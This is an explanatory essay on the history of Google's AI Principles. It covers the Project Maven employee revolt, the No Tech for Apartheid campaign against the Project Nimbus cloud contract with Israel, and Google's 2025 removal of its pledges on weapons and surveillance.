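# No Tech for Apartheid, Project Maven and the fate of Google's AI Principles

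## The Project Maven revolt and what Google promised in 2018

Google's AI Principles are the company's published rules for its own work in artificial intelligence. The first version, published in June 2018, listed four kinds of application Google would not pursue, including weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. It followed a revolt by thousands of employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to identify objects in drone video. From 2021, No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign of Google and Amazon workers and outside groups, argued that Project Nimbus, the two companies' cloud contract with the Israeli government, went against those pledges. Google removed the pledges in February 2025.

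### What Google did for Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Maven's software marked vehicles, people and other objects in the footage, and an analyst then judged whether they mattered. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article that first disclosed Google's role, reported that the Pentagon wanted Maven to detect up to 38 categories of object and could also use it to track individuals as they came and went.

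Early versions of the software worked badly. Special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the programme. They later found that it could sometimes help, though more than half of its detections were still wrong.

Google described its role as small. A spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was providing access to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. The spokesperson said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Internal documents suggest closer involvement than Google described. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) cites a project timeline that records a Google Cloud team's visit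 to Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the analysts who would use the product. Google engineers kept working with the military to improve the product, including its user interface, and were considering "more challenging use-cases" than detecting, classifying and tracking objects.

Google staff also gave different figures for the contract's value. Diane Greene, Google's cloud chief, told employees it was "only" for $9 million. In a September 2017 email, Aileen Black of the defence sales team put the whole deal at $25–30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Black also told colleagues to expect spending of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this as Google's own expected revenue, but Black's wording could equally describe the Pentagon's budget for all of Maven. Either way, the $250 million was a forecast, not the value of a signed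 contract.

Google's sales team also wanted the work because of a far larger opportunity, the Pentagon's plan to move its data to the cloud. Black called Maven "directly related" to that plan and reported that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification. Google worked through an intermediary, ECS Federal, and the contract's terms barred any press release without both sides' consent. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief scientist, warned colleagues that the story would be "red meat to the media".

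### The revolt, March to June 2018

Some engineers were already refusing military work. A group that colleagues called the "Group of Nine" declined to build an air gap, a security feature that isolates a system from other networks. Google needed the feature for sensitive government contracts. Current and former employees told BNN Bloomberg (2018) that this boycott helped set off the larger protest.

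News of Maven spread on an internal mailing list in late February 2018, and Gizmodo published it in March. Greene assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. But employees argued in a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that once Google had delivered the technology, the military could easily use it to assist in those tasks. The letter, which became public on 4 April, opened with the line "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprinted it in full. The employees demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately, and that it publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

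Accounts of the number of signatures differ because it rose through the spring. Global News reported some 3,000 in early April, and Gizmodo (2018) nearly 4,000 in May. By the start of June the number had passed 4,600, according to a Reuters source in a report carried by Firstpost. Gizmodo, which first reported the resignations, put them at about a dozen, and Reuters's source said at least 13. Some other accounts put the figure in the dozens, which these reports do not support. Some of those who left objected to any military work, others objected to handing potentially lethal judgements to algorithms, and several said that executives had stopped listening.

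In mid-May outside researchers joined the protest through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* tied Maven to "signature strikes", in which the United States targets people because of patterns in surveillance footage rather than anything they are known to have done. Its signatories also predicted that as commanders came to trust the object recognition, they would be tempted to reduce or drop human review. The letter asked Google to end the contract, to develop no military technology, to keep users' personal data out of military operations, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. By 25 June it had 1,179 signatures, including those of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

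Greene gave way on 1 June, telling cloud staff that the 18-month contract would run to its end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", as Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. Greene gave a practical reason, saying that Google would not choose Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Gizmodo's account of the meeting, which Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduced. People with knowledge of the decision told The Intercept (2018) that Google was not giving up other military AI contracts.

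### What the pledges ruled out

Six days later, on 7 June, Pichai published the AI Principles on Google's blog. Seven objectives came first, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. Then came four kinds of application in which Google would not "design or deploy" AI:

1. Technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
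2. Weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury.
3. Surveillance tools that collect or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Anything with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The weapons clause is much narrower than the ban on warfare technology that staff had asked for. It plainly covers a missile guidance system. Software that labels trucks in drone video is harder to place, because its principal purpose is to sort images. Whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many human decisions one thinks must come between the label and the strike to make its role indirect. The word "implementation" lets a reviewer consider what a customer does with a tool as well as what Google made it for. But if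 injury must be the principal use, the clause would allow a cloud platform that an army uses for payroll, logistics and some targeting.

The surveillance clause implies that some surveillance is acceptable, but Google named no treaty, court or other authority to determine which. Governments disagree about what the norms allow, especially about spying abroad, so a reviewer could approve a great deal by pointing to common practice.

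Google's criteria for judging likely uses mattered as much as the four exclusions. The company said it would consider whether it was offering a general-purpose tool, adapting a tool for a customer or building something custom, and whether the technology was unique or widely available. Both tests favour selling standard cloud services. Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and militaries in many areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague on the day it was published, in an article headlined *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

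Google decided whether its own projects complied with the principles. A December 2018 update described three levels of review: a "responsible innovation" team for first assessments, a group of senior experts from across the parent company, Alphabet, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. The company called the principles "intentionally high-level", to leave room for changing circumstances, and reported more than 100 reviews in six months. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) described a separate body inside Google Cloud that vetted custom deals. Any employee could request a review and outside experts sometimes advised, but the executive council made the final decision. The process as Google described it gave nobody outside the company the power to stop a project. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reported that the central team had moved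 into the company's compliance office, and repeated the four exclusions unchanged.

### The first test

A week after Google published its AI principles, Abdul Rahim, Amnesty International's researcher on arms and AI, pointed out that the company already had to decide whether Maven complied with them. The project had nine months left to run. In *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google's new principles*, Abdul Rahim argued that if Google thought Maven broke the principles, it had no excuse for not cancelling the project at once, and if it thought Maven complied, the principles must have "fundamental loopholes". Abdul Rahim also asked who would decide which principles of international law were "widely accepted".

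Pichai's text did not mention Maven, and Google kept working on the project until the contract ended. The handover makes it harder to defend this as keeping a commitment to a customer. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email that an unnamed company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, using basic computing rather than Google's AI services. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor, according to the email, which The Intercept (2019) obtained. The reviewers had therefore considered the programme that set off the revolt and found that Google could keep supplying it with computing power. The wording of the principles allowed this because they covered AI that Google designed or deployed and treated general-purpose tools more leniently.

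Gradient Ventures, Google's fund for AI start-ups, backed companies whose products analysed battlefield drone data for the Army and helped police fly surveillance drones over American cities. Some employees told The Intercept (2019) that these investments appeared to circumvent the principles and Google's commitment to vet and disclose such uses.

### JEDI

The best-known evidence that the pledges had force is Google's withdrawal, on 8 October 2018, from bidding for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract. JEDI was the Pentagon's plan to put its data in a commercial cloud, at a price of up to $10 billion over ten years. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* quoted a Google spokesman, whose first reason was that "we couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles". The second was that parts of the contract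 went beyond Google's government security certifications. The spokesman also objected to the Pentagon's insistence on a single vendor, and said that Google would have offered "a compelling solution for portions" of the work if several companies could have shared it.

The Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, credited "sustained" pressure from employees for Google's decision not to bid on JEDI, according to Nix (2018), in *Google won't bid on $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing deal*. That pressure may well have contributed, but Google was also poorly placed to win. Reuters reported in Firstpost that Google had provisional clearance for data of "moderate" sensitivity while Amazon and Microsoft held higher clearances, and that many in the Pentagon and the industry expected Amazon to get the job. Google was also ready to bid for portions of JEDI, so it did not regard a military cloud as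 off limits. The episode is fair evidence that the principles entered into decisions about large deals, but weak evidence that they could have outweighed a contract Google had a realistic chance of winning. A smaller case from the December 2018 update may count for more. Google says there that it held back a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions, a decision that a missing clearance would not explain.

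### Maven without Google

Maven continued after Google left. AI News (2019) reported that the data-analysis company Palantir had taken up the project, and wrote that the contract was "happily picked up by another company". According to Kraus, however, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after 2019 with a different firm maintaining them, until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work. Palantir had been building a separate platform since 2018, where soldiers could see Maven's detections alongside other data. This platform became the Maven Smart System. Microsoft and Amazon also worked on the programme.

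The system now does much more than label video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that it combines drone and satellite imagery, radar and intercepted signals on one map. A user can select a target that the AI has detected, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach, and order the strike from the same screen. US forces used it to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran. One strike that day hit a school, according to media reports cited in Pigman's *AI at war* (2026); the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed. Google may return to Maven, since the Pentagon has named it as one of the candidates to supply the system with a language model.

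Some people inside the programme go further and say the refusal cost lives. In 2021, a US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. One team member wrote that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the software. It is hard to be confident of this, because the early detections were often wrong. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus thinks this criticism is too sweeping, because software can spot civilians whom people miss, but agrees that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, because quicker targeting can also mean more strikes.

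The protesters had answered the argument about other suppliers in advance. They wrote in April 2018 that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not make the work any less risky for Google, and added, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." This argument is about Google's own responsibility, so it does not depend on whether Maven went ahead. The critics' 2018 predictions about what Maven would become have so far been more accurate than Google's assurances. A person still approves each target, but one officer described to Manson approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Chris Donahue, the general who expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine, agreed with Manson that it is a weapons system.

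## The Nimbus campaign and its charge that Google was evading its pledges

In April 2021, two years after Google's part in Maven ended, Israel's Finance Ministry announced that Google and Amazon had won a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli state with cloud computing. Under the contract, known as Project Nimbus, the companies run data centres in Israel and rent storage, computing power and AI tools to government bodies. The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022) quotes the ministry's announcement, which named "the defense establishment" among the intended users.

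Google hoped to earn far more than its share of the $1.2 billion. According to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), Google staff estimated in January 2021 that an Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, partly by serving banks and companies such as the drug maker Teva. The Verge noted that the deal also gave Google some clout with other potential military and intelligence customers.

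The contract runs for an initial seven years, and Israel can extend it to as many as 23. Neither company may shut down the service or refuse it to a particular government body, even in response to a boycott. When reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer whether Google could ever end its service to the government, the lawyer replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no."

### From an open letter to a campaign

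On 12 October 2021 The Guardian published a letter in which Google and Amazon workers called on their employers to pull out of Nimbus and cut ties with the Israeli military. Common Dreams (2021) reported that nearly 100 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed by then, all anonymously for fear of retaliation. The signers saw Nimbus as part of a pattern that included contracts with the Pentagon, US immigration enforcement and police departments. Gabriel Schubiner, a software engineer and researcher at Google, and Bathool Syed, a content strategist at Amazon, then gave their names in an NBC News article, according to Arab News' *Google and Amazon employees call on tech businesses to end contracts*.

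Two advocacy groups, Jewish Voice for Peace and MPower Change, helped turn the letter into a public campaign, No Tech for Apartheid, which more than 40 organisations backed. Its model was No Tech for ICE, a campaign by the Latino group Mijente against technology companies' work for US immigration enforcement. Workers circulated petitions inside Google and Amazon while supporters demonstrated at conferences and offices. In June 2024 more than 1,100 students and young workers pledged not to take jobs at the two companies until they left Nimbus.

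Google told KQED that the people organising against Nimbus "largely don't work at Google". Most of the protesters KQED met at one December demonstration were not employees, though a few were. The campaign also began with much less support inside Google than the Maven protest, which thousands of employees had joined.

The workers used many of the same methods as the 2018 protesters, including an open letter, leaks to the press and resignations. There is less evidence that the same people led both protests. Jack Poulson, director of the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, gave The Intercept the address of a training portal for Nimbus users. He had resigned from Google in protest in 2018, but The Intercept did not say Maven was the reason.

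Workers who opposed Nimbus could quote Google's own AI Principles. An employee named Skaf, who had joined Google in 2009, questioned in 2021 whether Nimbus complied with them and later signed a petition to drop the contract. In March 2024 Skaf asked colleagues in an internal post whether Google should cancel Nimbus to "respect its principles". These details come from Skaf's lawsuit against Google, which a judge summarised in an opinion excerpted in Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026).

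Israeli officials drafting the contract also worried that a supplier might cut Israel off under pressure from employees or shareholders. +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported this in October 2025 from leaked Finance Ministry documents, in an investigation that The Wire republished. The Intercept had already speculated in 2022 that Israel had Maven in mind. The later investigation does not mention Maven, but the contract ruled out the kind of concession that the Maven protesters had won.

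### Why Nimbus is harder to judge than Maven

Maven used AI for a specific task for a military customer, while Nimbus gives a whole government access to a catalogue of general services. The same image-recognition tool could sort crop photographs for one ministry and surveillance footage for another. The 2018 principles were more lenient on general-purpose tools than on custom work. One employee told The Intercept in 2022 that Google interpreted the principles so narrowly that they did not cover companies or governments buying Google Cloud services.

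To prove that Nimbus broke the weapons pledge, critics would need to know what Israeli agencies did with Google's AI. The same employee said that Google had "no technical capacity to monitor" this. The campaign therefore has a stronger case that Google evaded its pledges than that it broke them. Google had promised to consider how customers were likely to use its AI, then signed a contract under which it could not see or stop most of those uses. Critics can check this charge against the contract and Google's internal papers even while the uses remain secret.

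### What Google offered

The public knew almost nothing about the services in Nimbus until 2022, when The Intercept obtained training documents and videos from the project's portal. They showed that Google was offering Israeli agencies its full range of cloud AI tools, including face detection, object tracking and software meant to recognise emotions in pictures, speech and writing. The materials also mentioned courses for particular agencies, giving the Ministry of Defense as an example.

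Google limits some of these tools more than others. Its ready-made image model, Cloud Vision, detects faces but does not identify people. AutoML lets customers train a model on their own data for almost any purpose, then download it and run it on devices outside Google's cloud. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an AI auditing company, warned that police or soldiers could put such a model on a body camera or phone without Google knowing.

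These materials are good evidence of what Google made available, including to the defence ministry. They contain no details of actual use, so they are not evidence that anyone used it for surveillance or targeting. Most were standard lessons that Google also appears to have given other cloud customers.

### What Google knew before it signed

Google's internal documents support the charge of evasion more directly. The New York Times reported parts of them in December 2024, and The Intercept published more the following May. Three months before Google won the contract, its staff warned that its cloud could be linked to "human rights violations, including Israeli activity in the West Bank". They expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software, and noted that Google could not restrict what the defence ministry or Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, moved onto the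 cloud.

Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI and machine learning from the Israeli military. The training materials suggest Google did not follow this advice. Google's staff also recommended seeking further assurances from Israel before going ahead, but it is unclear whether Israel gave any.

Before Google signed the Nimbus contract, its staff warned that Nimbus could be abused and that the company might be unable to detect or stop the abuse. Google signed despite the second warning, which is the strongest evidence that it knowingly accepted a deal on which it could not enforce its own rules. The warnings do not prove that abuse took place, and companies should write such assessments before risky deals.

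### Google's reply and the contract terms

Google has given much the same answer for years. It says Nimbus is for Israeli ministries that use its commercial cloud and agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It also says the work is "not directed at" classified or very sensitive material, or at military computing connected with weapons or intelligence, according to a spokesperson quoted in The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024). In October 2024 an employee asked Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, how the company was keeping its Nimbus work consistent with the AI Principles. Walker made the same two points, according to a transcript in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024).

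Google's internal papers partly support the claim about classified work. Its staff expected Israel to handle that work under a separate contract, code-named Natrolite. Google did not answer when The Intercept asked about its role in that contract. But the staff also expected unclassified work from the defence ministry and Shin Bet under Nimbus. They planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information withheld from the rest of Google and train with Israeli security agencies.

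The phrase "not directed at" describes Google's stated purpose for the contract without limiting what the customer may do. The Israeli contract documents allow the government to make "any use of any service" in the catalogue.

The reply about terms of service has a similar weakness. Google's public terms forbid uses that can cause death or serious injury. Under the Israeli documents, however, only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply to Nimbus, and the Finance Ministry told The Intercept that those terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether they still include the ban. Google's staff saw a "relatively low risk" that Israel would break the acceptable use policy, because a government was unlikely to post harmful content. They seem to have understood the policy as a rule against things like viruses and sexual imagery.

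The October 2025 investigation, which drew on leaked documents including a finalised version of the contract, suggests that Google would have little power to act even if its usual terms did apply. Google and Amazon are not allowed to restrict Israel's use of their products, even when that use breaks their terms of service, and they face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they try. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

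Microsoft, whose separate contracts with Israel lack such restrictions, was able to cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some of its products in September 2025, after journalists reported that Israel had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Google and Amazon reportedly won the Nimbus contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions.

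The leaked documents also describe a secret signal. If a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must make a payment based on that country's dialling code. For the United States (+1), the payment would be 1,000 shekels. Google called any suggestion that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong", but would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Neither company said whether it had ever used the signal.

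### Evidence of military use

In February 2024 the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate said publicly that "phenomenal things are happening in battle" because of Nimbus, but gave no details. Israeli security sources told the +972 investigators that the army had made extensive use of data centres and other infrastructure set up through Nimbus. These statements are good evidence that the army uses Nimbus, but they do not distinguish Google's contribution from Amazon's or show what any particular AI tool did.

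Two state-owned weapons makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, must buy any cloud services through Nimbus unless they obtain an exemption. The Intercept (2025) reported that Amazon's financial data and emails show it supplied both firms in 2024 and 2025. The article also names Israel Aerospace Industries as a Google customer, but gives less detail.

The evidence about Google's own conduct became stronger in January 2025, when The Washington Post reported that Google employees had hurried to give the Israeli military more access to AI tools in the weeks after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. One employee had warned that the defence ministry might turn to Amazon if Google did not approve its requests. The digital rights group EFF says Google also signed a consulting deal with the ministry in March 2024, based on the Nimbus platform.

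Critics also cite an April 2024 +972 report that the Israeli military used facial recognition in Google Photos to identify Palestinians in Gaza. Because Google Photos is a consumer product, the report raises questions about Google's enforcement of its rules but is not evidence about Nimbus.

A former Google employee made the most specific allegation of a breach in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, in August 2025. According to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026), someone with an Israeli military email address asked Google's cloud division in July 2024 for help getting Gemini, Google's main AI model, to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. The name on the request matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company that the complaint describes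 as a military contractor. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and the CloudEx employee later reported that the problem had resolved itself.

This was the same kind of task as Maven, so it bears more directly on the pledges than anything in the Nimbus contract. The former employee alleged that Google had broken its policies on weapons and surveillance and had misled investors by repeating those policies in its filings. Google replied that it had given the standard help-desk information it would give any customer. It also said the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for any meaningful use.

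The argument based on spending is weak. After a free allowance, Google charges 15 cents a minute to track objects with a separate video service. At that rate, $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage beyond the allowance, which is little for an air force but enough for a useful trial. The 2018 pledges also made no exception for small accounts.

Google's stronger argument is that it answered an ordinary support question, since the principles were more lenient about general-purpose tools. The complaint links the request to operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence, and the Post does not say that the account was part of Nimbus. The SEC declined to comment, and a complaint does not necessarily lead to an investigation.

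EFF, one of Google's sharper critics, concedes in *Google and Amazon* (2026) that conclusive public evidence of specific abuses has not emerged for all the companies involved. But it argues that waiting for such proof is "willful blindness" when a company already knows the risks. That is a fair criticism of Google, whose own staff had predicted that the company would be unable to see what Israel was doing.

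### The 2024 sit-ins and dismissals

The war in Gaza turned a fairly quiet campaign into an open conflict with management. In March 2024 Google fired a cloud engineer who interrupted a company event by shouting "I refuse to build technology that empowers genocide". Two other workers told TIME that they had resigned over Nimbus within the previous month (*Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel*).

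On 16 April, No Tech for Apartheid led protests at Google offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. Workers in New York and Sunnyvale held sit-ins for nearly ten hours, and some occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, Google's cloud chief. They demanded that Google cancel Nimbus and deal with the harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees. Police arrested nine people who refused to leave, four of them in New York.

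Google dismissed 28 workers within days of the sit-ins (Alba and Love, 2024) and about 20 more the following week. The campaign put the total at around 50. Google said the protesters had disrupted its business (The Washington Times, 2024). Its termination notices cited the code of conduct and the policy on harassment and discrimination, Courthouse News reported. No Tech for Apartheid called the dismissals a "flagrant act of retaliation" and said some of those dismissed had not directly taken part in the sit-ins. Google denied this. The campaign also said it had not heard from a single executive about its concerns in three years of organising.

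On 29 April a group of the dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US workers' right to organise. They argued that their protest concerned their own working conditions, and they asked for their jobs back. No ruling has been publicly reported. A similar case suggests that the complaint may be difficult to win. Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings* reports that a board attorney concluded Microsoft had acted lawfully when it dismissed two organisers of a Gaza protest, because the event was not clearly enough tied to their work. The Google workers have a somewhat better argument, since they were also protesting about the treatment of colleagues.

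That part of the protest is also central to the workers' lawsuits. Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, protects people who oppose discrimination at work, but not people who only oppose their employer's contracts. In September 2025 a federal judge in California let a group of former employees pursue a Title VII retaliation claim but dismissed their state-law claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (2025). In July 2026 a New York judge allowed part of Skaf's suit to proceed and dismissed the rest. Neither judge decided whether Google had retaliated, and the courts can resolve both cases without deciding whether Nimbus broke the AI Principles.

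### The Google DeepMind letter

In May 2024, a month after the sit-ins, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter against military contracts. The laboratory builds the Gemini models that Google sells through its cloud. TIME reported in August that the signatories considered any involvement with militaries or weapons makers contrary to the AI Principles. They said they were not taking a position on any particular conflict, though they cited reporting on Google's work for the Israeli defence ministry.

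The signatories asked managers to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to end military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and to create a body to prevent future military use. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told staff in June that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Her statement repeated Google's existing policy and did not address what cloud customers did with the models. Staff told TIME that Google had met none of the demands by August.

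Managers were still unwilling to discuss Nimbus a year later. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who has since resigned, asked to raise it at a team meeting in 2025, but a senior manager refused.

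## The February 2025 revision and Google's case for it

On 30 January 2025, Google's AI Principles page still listed the four kinds of application the company would not pursue. Google had removed the list by the end of 4 February. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) confirmed the earlier wording from a copy in the Internet Archive. A Google spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about the company's policies on weapons and surveillance.

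Google announced the change in the second half of a blog post about its annual report on responsible AI. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, wrote the post, *Responsible AI*. They said the principles would now focus on "three core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They did not mention weapons, surveillance or the deleted list.

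### The old text and the new

Google's *AI Principles*, as they stood in May 2024, required every project to serve seven objectives and fall outside four exclusions. The 2025 version contains only general aims, grouped under three tenets.

| Subject | Before 4 February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None whose principal purpose is injury | No mention |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
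| Overall harm | No project likely to cause it; where there is a material risk, benefits must substantially outweigh risks | Likely benefits must substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence to keep work in line with them |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

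The revised principles still include international law and human rights, but as aims rather than as grounds for refusing a project. Google now promises to use human oversight, due diligence and "feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with them, as well as with "user goals" and "social responsibility". The clause was still in place on 24 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that keeps dated copies of company policies. The clause does not rank these aims, although an army's goals may well conflict with a strict view of human rights. It also does not define appropriate oversight, which could mean a person who approves every target or one who supervises a system that fires by itself.

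Hassabis and Manyika said Google would judge each project by assessing "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" and considering whether the work needed custom research or relied on widely available technology. They added that Google's product policies and terms of use still contained prohibitions, for example on illegal use. Most of this was already in the 2018 principles, including the comparison of benefits with risks and the distinction between custom and general-purpose work. But under the revised principles, Google no longer rules out a project simply because it is a weapon.

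### Target selection under each text

Suppose an air force asks Google to build software that searches live drone video for people and vehicles and ranks them as targets. An officer approves each strike.

Under the 2018 text, a reviewer would have started with the software's purpose. Software that ranks targets for a strike has little purpose except to help injure people, so the weapons clause would probably have ruled it out, however many lives it might save. Someone who wanted the contract could have argued that Google's contribution was indirect because the officer made the decision. But Google took a stricter view when it published the principles. Project Maven's software only labelled objects, yet a company representative told The Verge in June 2018 that Google would probably not have joined the project had the principles existed earlier.

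Under the 2025 text, the reviewer has to estimate consequences. The software might mistakenly target fewer civilians than tired analysts would, and it might keep the air force's own troops out of danger. It might also mark the wrong people, make strikes more frequent by speeding up targeting, or lead officers to approve its suggestions without checking them. The reviewer would then ask about testing, monitoring and human oversight, and could count the officer's approval as oversight. Two conscientious reviewers could reach opposite decisions without breaking the principles.

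Their estimates would also depend on facts that a military customer may keep secret, such as the error rate in combat and the rules for opening fire. As with Project Nimbus, Google could weigh benefits and risks before signing a contract but could not easily find out later whether it had been right.

The two versions differ much less if the air force rents a general video-analysis model and writes the ranking software itself. The 2018 principles were already lenient on general-purpose tools, and a reviewer could have approved that deal under either version.

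### Google's reasons

Hassabis and Manyika began by saying that AI had gone from a niche research topic to a technology that was becoming "as pervasive as mobile phones and the internet itself", and that countless organisations now built their own applications on it. Governments and standards bodies, including the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and the US standards agency NIST, had meanwhile published common guidance, and Google now used NIST's framework for its own annual report.

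Their other reason was political. They described a global competition for leadership in AI "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They said companies and governments that share values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". This argument appears only in the announcement. The principles themselves do not mention democracies or limit Google's military or security work to democratic customers.

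Hassabis defended the decision the following week at an AI summit in Paris. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He argued that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely suited to do so, because capable models were now available from many companies and countries and Western democratic values were under threat. His examples were defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision, but said some countries were building them anyway.

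The spread of general-purpose AI is a good reason to rewrite the weapons clause, but it does not explain why Google removed the clause without replacing it. A test of "principal purpose" suits a product built for one job. Gemini can draft letters, write code and interpret aerial photographs, so it has no single purpose. Reviewers who looked only at the model could approve almost any military sale, while reviewing what each customer did with it would require Google to monitor uses that it often cannot see. These problems are a reason to write a clearer rule about uses, such as a ban on choosing human targets.

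The new international standards do not fill the gap either. NIST's framework is a voluntary guide to managing risk and does not specify which weapons a company should refuse. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, an article favouring the revision from the education company DeepLearning.AI, acknowledged that no widely accepted global framework governs AI in combat.

The political argument is harder to assess, partly because Hassabis made two claims that seem to conflict. He called AI technology a commodity but also claimed that Google was uniquely able to help democracies, which would have less need of Google's models if everyone could get capable ones. His interview with TIME, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), resolves most of this conflict. He regarded freely downloadable models such as Llama and DeepSeek as a commodity because they were "pretty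 good" and anyone could use them for anything. For custom work, Google planned to concentrate on areas where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and Hassabis thought it had a moral duty to help there.

Google could have done that work without removing the exclusions, however. The 2018 pledges allowed cybersecurity work with militaries and did not prohibit defending people against a biological attack. The revision matters most for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, and neither Hassabis nor Manyika gave an example of such work that Google should do.

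### The case from outside supporters

Andrew Ng, who founded the research team Google Brain, supported the change more bluntly. Two days after the announcement, he told an audience of mostly military veterans, "I'm very glad that Google has changed its stance", according to Kowatek's *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. Ng, who was not at Google during the Maven protests, could not understand how an American company could refuse to help soldiers risking their lives for the country. He also argued that the key to American AI safety was keeping up with China technologically, and expected AI drones to "completely revolutionize the battlefield".

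*Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, from the company Ng founded, makes a similar case with more attention to the ethics. It argues that democracies have a right to defend themselves, that their citizens owe support to those who fight, and that "refusing to engage with it doesn't make the risks go away". It also points out that Google had become an exception. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all removed restrictions on military uses in 2024, and the defence contractors Anduril, Northrop Grumman and Palantir had taken up work while Google stayed out.

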